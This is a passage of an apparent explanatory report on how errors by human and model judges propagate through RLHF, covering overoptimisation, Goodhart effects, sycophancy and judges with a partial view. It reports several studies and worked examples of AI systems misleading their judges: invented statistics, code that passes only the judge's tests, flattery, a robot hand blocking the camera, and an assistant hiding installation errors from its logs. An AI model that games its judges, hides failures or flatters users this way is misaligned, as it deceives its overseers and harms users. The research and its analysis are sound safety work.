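Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better answer. Its leaderboard gives each model a single Bradley–Terry score. If β varies between pairs of models, the votes should contain loops that single scores cannot reproduce, like the one in the three-answer example.

Xing looked for such loops in 57,477 of these contests. After excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing kept the largest connected group, which had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. Some loops would appear by chance, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes in which a single score per model gave the exact odds. Loops accounted for an average of 2.5% of the variation in these simulations, and for at least 4.2% in fewer than 1 in 100 of them (p = 0.008).

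The votes therefore do not fit single scores exactly, although the scores still account for about 96% of the variation. The result also weakens if ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Xing acknowledges that it does not prove inattention is the cause. The votes come from many people and prompts, and pooling them can create loops by itself. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists other possible reasons, such as people wanting different things, or different qualities deciding different comparisons. Xing's breakdown by topic only weakly supports the inattention explanation. The excess was largest for coding questions, where answers take effort to check, but that result could be chance (p = 0.088), and there was no excess for mathematics, where answers can be just as hard to check.

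*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, points to a cause other than inattention. It analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and compared closely related models with unrelated ones. Votes between near-copies were more one-sided than the models' scores predicted. Bakshi and colleagues argue that if inattention were the main cause, these votes would be closer to even than predicted, because near-copies are hard to tell apart. Excluding ties, the log odds between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). For different sizes of one generation, the figure was 1.26. For example, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their votes, excluding ties, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

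Their explanation is that near-copies share most of their features, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. In Xing's formula, this means a higher β for similar pairs. The Arena votes therefore support the claim that β varies, and that scores may mislead as a result, but they give less support to inattention as the reason. Both studies rank whole models over many prompts, whereas a reward model scores individual answers to a given prompt. Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesize that the same problem arises in reward models.

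### Confident wording and missed errors

Studies that check judges against a more careful assessment give more direct evidence of hidden differences. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models of that year. Some answers came from models with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative, and others from models instructed to sound cautious and unsure. The researchers told the crowdworkers to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, and later carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

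| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the authoritative answers and the most in the cautious ones, which is the reverse of the true order of the three styles. More crowdworkers of the same kind would have produced the same wrong order with greater precision.

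Carelessness doesn't explain this well. In the first part of the study, the researchers sometimes included an answer to a different question, and crowdworkers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. They also agreed fairly well with each other about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But people who overlook the same errors will agree that an answer is fine, so agreement between judges is poor evidence of accuracy. Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in the misplaced answers, although a statement's truth doesn't depend on the question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their judgements on specific points.

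The researchers' own check is the weakest part of the comparison, because they knew what they were testing and concede that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes, so the wording itself may not have made the models more accurate. But neither point easily explains why crowdworkers missed so much more in the authoritative answers.

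A separate group rated the answers for overall quality, and factual errors lowered those ratings much less than a refusal to answer did. This matters for RLHF because a judge typically gives one overall verdict without being asked about facts separately. More time may not help judges catch errors either. In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, cited by Casper and colleagues, people with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries.

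*Whose Gold?* (2026) examines 10,461 comparisons that both crowdworkers and screened experts had judged. The two groups disagreed on many of them, but their judgments ranked the six models in nearly the same order. A reward model learns from the individual comparisons, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that its training data is good.

### When experts disagree

Experts also disagree, and then it may be unclear whether any of them is wrong. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scales, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and potential for harm.

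Their scores still differed widely. The intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability, is 1 when judges give identical scores and near 0 when the scores barely reflect differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors, all below the common minimum of 0.40. Some of the largest disagreements were over answers about suicide and self-harm, and the smallest were over answers about attention deficit disorder.

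Much of the disagreement had a consistent direction. One psychiatrist, Rater A, scored higher than Rater C in 52% of cases and lower in only 15%. The gap was widest on whether an answer was clear about the limits of an AI system. On this factor, Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

In interviews afterwards, Rater C said that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both had read the answers correctly but judged them by different standards.

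Having the judges compare answers would remove some of this disagreement, because the intraclass correlation used here treats a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. But Rater C gave nearly every answer the same score for clarity about limits, so there is little ranking to recover from those scores. The two psychiatrists may also still choose differently when only one of two answers includes the reminder.

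Collecting more ratings would make their average more reliable. By the standard formula, averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the overall reliability from 0.27 to 0.53, and averaging ten similar psychiatrists' ratings would raise it to about 0.79. But the average would still combine different standards, and Jafari and colleagues argue that it may match no clinician's actual judgement. An answer that scores 4 by one standard and 2 by the other gets a 3, the same as an answer that is mediocre by both.

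This counts as error if the psychiatrists would agree given full information and enough thought, because then at least one of them is misjudging the answers now. If they would still differ, each answer has two true values, and a single reward cannot represent both. The interviews suggest they would still differ, but only three psychiatrists took part, and they gave their reasons after they had finished rating.

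## How training amplifies the judge's errors

Training makes high-scoring answers more common. An answer can score highly because it is good or because judges overestimate it, and training on the score alone reinforces both kinds of answer. How much harm this does depends on how the judges' errors relate to true value and on how strongly developers optimize for the score.

### Choosing the answer that looks best

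The effect is easiest to calculate for best-of-n sampling. A model writes n answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Developers sometimes use this method instead of training the policy, and it favours high scores in much the same way.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers whose true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's errors follow the same distribution and are independent of true value. An answer's apparent value is the sum of its true value and the judge's error, so apparent values have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the answer that looks best has an average apparent value of about 3.55. True value and error vary equally, so each contributes half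 of this on average. The answer's true value is therefore about 1.77 on average, and the judge overestimates it by the same amount.

Selection has still improved quality, since an answer picked at random would be worth 0 on average. But the judge's errors, which cancel out over many answers, have produced a large overestimate of the one answer the user receives. A developer who looked only at the scores would think the improvement was twice as large as it is.

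*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for independent normal errors. The gain in true value equals the gain in apparent value times the variance of true value, divided by the sum of the variances of true value and error. If true value has a spread of 1 and the errors have a spread of 2, only a fifth of the apparent gain is real, and the best-looking of 100 answers is worth about 1.12. Under this rule, a higher score always means a better answer on average, however noisy the judge is.

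The rule fails when errors depend on true value, as they did for the chess judge, who underrated the strongest move and overrated the weakest. Suppose the errors still have a spread of 2 but have a correlation of −0.8 with true value. Each extra point of true value lowers the error by 1.6 points on average, so it makes an answer look 0.6 points worse. The variance of apparent value is 1 + 4 − 2 × 1.6 = 1.8, so each extra point of apparent value goes with an average drop of 0.6/1.8, or 1/3, of a point in true value. On average, the best-looking of 100 answers has an apparent value of about 3.36 and a true value of about −1.12, which is worse than the average of 0 for an answer picked at random.

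Harder selection makes this worse. The table gives the average true value of the chosen answer as the number of answers grows.

| Answers to choose from | Independent errors, spread 1 | Errors of spread 2, correlation −0.8 | Independent errors, a few of them huge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | −0.69 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | −1.12 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −1.45 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | −1.72 | about 0 |

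Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same fraction for errors that correlate with true value. They assume that true value varies more than the error does, so the error can never fall by a full point for each point that true value rises, and the reversal in the third column can't happen. Selection then keeps raising true value without limit, even though apparent value becomes almost useless for telling the highest-scoring answers apart. Selecting with a judge is therefore fairly safe if the judge's errors vary less than the answers' true value, at least when everything is normally distributed.

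### Rare but enormous errors

In the last column of the table, the errors are independent of true value and mostly have a spread of 1. But one answer in 1,000 contains something that fools the judge into adding between 10 and 1,000 points to its score. Among 100 answers there is usually no such answer, and selection works almost normally. Among 10,000 there are about ten, and the one that fools the judge most wins. Its quality has almost no effect on the choice, so on average it is no better than a random answer.

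This is a crude version of a heavy-tailed error, meaning one whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has a sufficiently thinner tail, the average true value of the selected answers falls back to its starting level as selection becomes extreme. If the errors are independent but light-tailed, true value can rise without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that for some distributions the expected true value can become infinitely negative.

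The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model may not prevent this. Developers normally measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is than the starting model to give an answer, averaged over the trained model's answers. Suppose the judge overrates one in a trillion of the starting model's answers by a million points. A trained model that gives such an answer once in 10,000 times raises its average score by 100 points, even if its other answers don't improve, at a KL divergence of only about 0.002. By comparison, picking the best-looking of 100 answers from the starting model gives a KL divergence of about 3.6.

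Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. Scores for ordinary answers looked roughly normally distributed, and a search for text with unusually high scores found only modest scores. This is somewhat reassuring about those models, but the researchers measured scores and had to infer the errors. They also doubt that real errors are independent of true value. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes another measure of distance, the Rényi divergence, and proves that limiting it keeps the score bounded for a broad class of heavy tails.

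People disagree about how inaccurate a judge must be before selection goes wrong. In a forum dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant argues that a slightly inaccurate reward is safe as long as it is roughly right everywhere, and that the danger comes from situations where people's ratings are spectacularly wrong. The other replies that they once tried to read as many pages a day as possible and drifted towards easy books. The page count was never wildly wrong as a measure of any one book, but it led them to choose the wrong ones. The calculations above support both points, since selection can be ruined by rare, huge errors or by moderate ones that consistently favour weaker answers.

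### When more training makes answers worse

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, were the first to carefully measure this effect in language models. They called it overoptimisation and linked it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

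The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, the gold score followed

best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

Quality improves with distance until the b term starts growing faster than the a term, and then it falls. With best-of-n sampling, the peak comes at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, it is best to pick from about 1,400 answers, and picking from more lowers the gold score. The team chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

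Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because under the rule above a higher score always means a better answer. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers that differ from those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length long after it stops helping. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the team warned that this might depend on their settings.

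One remedy is to collect fresh labels during training and refit the reward model. If the constants don't change, spreading the same distance over k rounds adds b × d × log k to the final gold score, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, but that each round helps less than the last.

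These experiments measure how far a policy exploits the difference between a reward model and its judge. The judge was the gold model, which was correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because real judges also choose answers that only appear to match what they want. New labels from the same people would not correct that error.

Later studies have found similar curves in other training setups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models with rubrics, written lists of criteria for scoring each answer. In its medical experiment, the independent quality score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined,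 while the training score kept rising to 72%. In its science experiment, quality fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

But true quality does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites 2025 work which found that it can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the judge's errors relate to the answers that selection favours. The table above shows three of these patterns.

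Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move with a given amount of data. Their theory treats training as a choice among normally distributed answers, as in the first calculation, except that the learner knows only the results of M comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

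where K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Moving the policy further than log M brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted about as well. When the number of comparisons, M, grows 500-fold over that range, √(log M) grows by only 40%. The pattern held when random errors changed a third of the labels. They did not test systematic errors, and they left human preferences to future work.

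*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more pessimistic result about much more capable systems. An agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes will do worse than one that acts at random, unless the reward contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designers want. Random behaviour would be useless but harmless. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces something of value. The proof assumes that perfect pursuit of an arbitrary goal would turn out much worse than random behaviour. It also assumes that the reward stays fixed, whereas developers can revise theirs if they notice the problem in time.

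### Wrong answers that convince people

If people's errors end up in the reward, training should make a system better at causing those errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, comparing language models before and after RLHF on two tasks where they could establish the right answer independently.

In QuALITY, a reading test, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a question and two possible answers. It had to choose one answer and argue for it. Several people working without a time limit had determined the correct answer. In APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the model had to write a program. The program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, an average of 34 tests.

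The team tried two reward models for QuALITY, one trained on people's verdicts on QuALITY arguments, given without a time limit, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For APPS, the team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so it imitated how its judges worked. Judges in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of human verdicts with each other (0.63).

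The judges were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering who could program in Python. They had three minutes for each QuALITY answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, and no judge saw the same question twice. The team drew 250 questions for each task.

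| | QuALITY, reward from verdicts on this task | QuALITY, reward from Chatbot Arena | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers judges approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correct answers | little change | −1.8 points | little change |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

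Judges approved of the trained models' answers more often, although the models were hardly any more accurate. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task's own reward, and by 18.3 points on APPS. For a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first QuALITY experiment, the judges were less accurate than random guessing after training.

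The judges put in at least as much effort after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the experiment, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people. When the team instead trained the models on actual correctness as a control, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

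Before training, the QuALITY model often gave inconsistent or irrelevant arguments for wrong answers, which made those answers easy to spot. After training, its arguments were consistent and sometimes used invented statistics or selective quotations from the passage. On APPS, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the judges relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the official tests but contained a mistake that was easy to find. The program written after training passed only 26.8% of them, but passed all of the judge's tests.

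All of this can happen without anyone intending it. As one participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* explains, feedback discourages every misleading answer that the judge catches and reinforces every one that the judge misses. The same pressure can teach a system to hide its failures from a judge who sees only part of what it does. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small program that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance on the model in their study, although a similar probe had almost perfectly detected a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

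The time limits probably account for part of the effect. Three minutes is too short to read a 5,000-token passage carefully, so the QuALITY judges had to depend on the model's argument. But the verdicts behind the first reward model came from people without a time limit, and that reward produced the largest rise in wrong verdicts. The models were small (about 7 billion parameters), and the judges could only say whether an answer was right, so the study shows that ordinary RLHF can have this effect but not how large the effect is in current assistants.

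More recent work has found a similar pattern with automatic scores in place of people. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with an imperfect reward. On 320 new questions, its answers grew 86 words longer and gained citations and legal jargon, and their score for looking lawyerly rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had got right before training, and only 4 right that it had got wrong. No people judged these answers, so the experiment does not show whether the new style would have fooled a lawyer.

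### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Much of the research on it goes back to Sharma and colleagues (2023), who studied preference data Anthropic had collected for training. People were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues also found that optimising against models of such preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement.

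Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a mild preference of this kind can become a strong habit. In the standard formulation of RLHF, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by

exp(reward / weight of the KL penalty)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Take a user who holds a false belief, and suppose the starting model agrees with it in 20% of its answers. Judges prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 62% of the time, which a Bradley–Terry fit turns into a reward gap of about 0.5. With a penalty weight of 0.5, training raises the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 40%. With a weight of 0.25, it raises the share to 65%. The judges' preference is the same in both cases, and only the strength of training differs.

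The change also depends on the starting model. If it almost never agrees with the false belief, training has few agreeing answers to promote, and moderate pressure has little effect. A model that is unsure of the facts is more vulnerable. In general, training increases agreement if that exponential factor is higher on average for agreeing answers than for other answers. Because the factor grows steeply, a few very high-scoring flattering answers can outweigh many low-scoring ones when the penalty is weak.

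Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. Corrections usually scored higher, but agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling amplified whichever tendency a prompt had, so as n grew it produced more sycophantic answers on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fewer on the rest.

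Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement, a penalty subtracted from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. Applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of such answers, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They have not tested how well the penalty preserves a model's other abilities.

The best-known failure of this kind is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update because it had made the model excessively flattering, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the update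 did well in the standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. A trial that asks people which model they prefer will tend to repeat the error that caused the problem. However, OpenAI diagnosed the cause only after the event. Shapira and colleagues describe most evidence on the subject as observational, so it cannot cleanly separate the effect of the reward from that of the training method.

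People seem to rate flattery highly, even when it is bad for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when users described deception or illegal behaviour. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

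An earlier version of the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model made either sycophantic or not. In the first experiment, people who got sycophantic answers were 62% more convinced that they were right and 28% less willing to make amends. In the second, the figures were 25% and 10%. Yet in both experiments they rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

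In the first experiment, the higher rating seems to be an error, at least if the community was right about the dispute. It is harder to tell whether the ratings in the second were wrong, since nobody outside had judged who was at fault. The researchers did not train a model on these ratings, but the participants were in the same position as users who press thumbs-up, because they were rating advice about themselves. Shapira and colleagues suspect that having people rate answers to their own questions makes flattery worse, because any misconception in the question will also affect the rating. They propose that independent judges would produce less sycophantic rewards, but have not tested this.

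### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

Not every error in the reward makes the trained system worse. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of their model, the push that training gives an answer at each moment is

probability of the answer × (its reward − the current average reward)

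An answer that scores above average becomes more likely, and the push is stronger if the answer is already common.

Two kinds of error are therefore mostly harmless. If a bad answer gets the wrong score but still scores below the starting average, training discourages it anyway. And if an answer is very unlikely at the start, its score has little influence, because the policy hardly ever produces it. The proof of this second result requires the answer to be exponentially rarer at the start the longer training lasts, so it gives little protection in a long run. The result also doesn't carry over to choosing the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers, because a search that wide can find rare mistakes.

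Errors can even help if they mark down mediocre answers. Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer, worth 1, in 1% of cases, a mediocre one, worth 0.5, in 30%, and a useless one, worth 0, in 69%. The average reward is 0.16. The push towards each answer is its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for the excellent answer and 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the mediocre one, about 12 times as strong. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre answer first, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. If the judge wrongly scores the mediocre answer at 0, the average falls to 0.01 and only the excellent answer gets a positive push.

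Marking down a mediocre answer can help an agent discover the best one only if the mediocre answer is better than the starting average and more likely than the best answer, and the best answer keeps its high score. The chess judge fails the last condition. It doesn't recognise the queen sacrifice as the strongest move, so marking down the quiet move doesn't help the agent discover the sacrifice.

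The proofs assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact calculations of each update. Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on real language models by changing the way reward models are scored. The standard measure is how often a reward model ranks two answers correctly, so every mistake counts equally. Versions that gave more weight to harmful mistakes usually predicted the quality of the trained model better, across several families of models. The relationship was still sometimes weak, so a reward model's test score doesn't reliably predict the result of training with it.

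## Modelling what the judge sees and believes happened

In early work on RLHF, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The judges watched it on video from one camera. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only seemed to be holding the ball. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

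The judges were right to want the hand to hold the ball, but they were mistaken about what had happened and so approved the wrong behaviour. A learner could have inferred what they wanted from the same approval if it had a belief model, which is an explicit account of what the judge thinks happened, given what the judge saw.

Adding visual cues like the white lines is the simpler fix when developers notice the problem and can improve the judge's view. But often they can't show the judge everything. People who rate a chatbot's answer usually haven't read the web pages it consulted, and an assistant that works with software may produce logs thousands of lines long.

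The agent can also interfere with what the judge observes, as the robot did by blocking the view. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) mention an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which a language model edited a file without a simulated judge knowing, and the judge then believed that the model had completed a checklist. Interference is not always harmful, since an assistant that leaves routine messages out of a log may be helping the reader.

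### What RLHF learns from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe the problem mathematically. The agent produces a history, meaning the full sequence of states it passes through. The judge sees only an observation of that history, such as a video clip or a log, and several histories may produce the same observation. The judge then assigns a probability to each history and scores the observation by its expected return:

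apparent return = sum over histories of (judge's probability for the history × its true return)

Suppose holding the ball is worth 10, missing it is worth 0, and a judge who sees the hand in front of the ball is 90% sure the hand is holding it. The apparent return is 9, whether or not the hand is holding the ball. The judge compares clips according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with apparent returns in place of true ones.

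Standard RLHF doesn't account for this. If each history always produces the same observation, with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns the apparent return, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. RLHF then selects the policy with the highest average apparent return. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

Under these generous assumptions, the judge knows what they want, weighs the probabilities correctly and otherwise makes only random errors. Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad with real people. Their analysis also leaves out agents that report on their own work, such as an AI asset manager that falsely assures its client that the investments are growing.

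### A hidden installation error

Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs software. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which are worth 1 to the user. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on the card. If CUDA installs, the user gains another 10, and if the installation fails, the user loses 5. The judge sees only the log. The assistant can make a short addition to the command that discards error messages, so that a failed installation doesn't appear in the log. A hidden failure carries an extra penalty, r, because users dislike having errors hidden from them.

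If the log shows only the drivers, the assistant has either stopped or hidden a failure. The judge's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure. Suppose r = 1, the suspicion is 0.3 and CUDA has a 50% chance of installing. The true return is 1 for stopping and 1 − 6 = −5 for a hidden failure. The judge can't tell them apart, so both have an apparent return of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8.

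| Policy after installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Install CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 5.1 |

The 5.1 is the average of 11 for a success and −0.8 for a hidden failure. RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors, although the user would be better off with the one that shows them. The judge overestimates each hidden failure by 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. Failures happen half the time, so the mean overestimation is 0.5 × 4.2 = 2.1.

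Training rewards hiding errors when a hidden failure looks better to the judge than an open one, which has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. To the judge, a hidden failure has an expected return of 1 − 6 × suspicion, which is greater than −4 if suspicion is below 5/6. (For other values of the penalty r, the threshold is 5/(5 + r).) Even a judge who thinks a bare log more likely than not conceals a failure, with a suspicion of 0.6, say, teaches the assistant to hide its errors. When Lang and colleagues trained policies on a simulated judge's choices, the policies switched between hiding and showing errors exactly at the predicted threshold.

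### Inflated appearances and costly displays

Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways a policy can go wrong under a partial view. In deceptive inflation, the agent causes more overestimation on average than the best policy would and gets a higher apparent return, as the assistant that hides errors does. In overjustification, the agent causes less underestimation on average than the best policy would, but gives up some true return to do so. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who has an hour a week with a supervisor and spends all of it on last week's work, when 15 minutes would have been enough. The supervisor gets a fuller picture, but they have no time left to plan.

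Their central theorem concerns cases where each history always produces the same observation. If RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, the worse policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any policy,

average apparent return − average true return = mean overestimation − mean underestimation

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best policy, so the left side is larger for the selected policy. The right side must then be larger too, through more overestimation or less underestimation. If overestimation is higher, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and if underestimation is lower, it meets the definition of overjustification. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

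Making judges more suspicious does not always solve the problem. It works in the first example, where a suspicion above 5/6 makes showing errors look best. But suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. The assistant should then stop after the drivers, because trying to install CUDA is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one third. With a suspicion of 0.9, the returns are as follows.

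| Policy after installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and show errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

An honest assistant that stops without attempting an installation leaves the same log as one that hides a failed attempt, and the judge assumes that a failure was hidden. RLHF therefore selects a policy that attempts the installation, even though it will probably fail, and lets the judge see any failure. This is a case of overjustification, and it leaves the user 3.5 worse off on average.

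With these chances, ordinary RLHF does not select the right policy, however much or little the judge trusts the assistant. An assistant that stops always leaves the ambiguous log, while one that hides errors leaves it only when the installation fails and sometimes has a success to show. Hiding errors therefore looks better to the judge than stopping, as long as success is possible.

In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the assistant has installed Python and can either stop or go on to install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, the installer reports only errors, so the log shows nothing after a success. The assistant can ask for a detailed log, which proves that the installation worked but which the user would rather not read. Compared with stopping, a successful installation is worth 5 and a failed one is worth −1. The detailed log lowers the value of a success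 by 1. The installation has a 50% chance of success. Trust is the probability the judge assigns to a successful installation when the log shows nothing about NumPy.

| Policy after installing Python | True return | Apparent return, trust 0.1 | Apparent return, trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy with the default log | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
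| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

If the judge's trust is below 0.3, the assistant learns to produce logs that nobody wants. With a more trusting judge, it learns to do nothing and take the credit, since an assistant that never tries to install NumPy never has an error to report. The default log is best for the user, but it never looks best to the judge, because doing nothing also produces a silent log.

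Apparent and true return would be equal if the judge knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly. A judge who knew that the assistant always tries to install CUDA and hides its errors would take a bare log as proof of failure and score it at −5. The apparent return of hiding errors would then be 3.0, the same as its true return. Lang and colleagues regard this assumption about the judge as unrealistic. Training also keeps changing the policy, so the judge would have to keep track of the changes.

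### Crediting the judgement to what the judge believed

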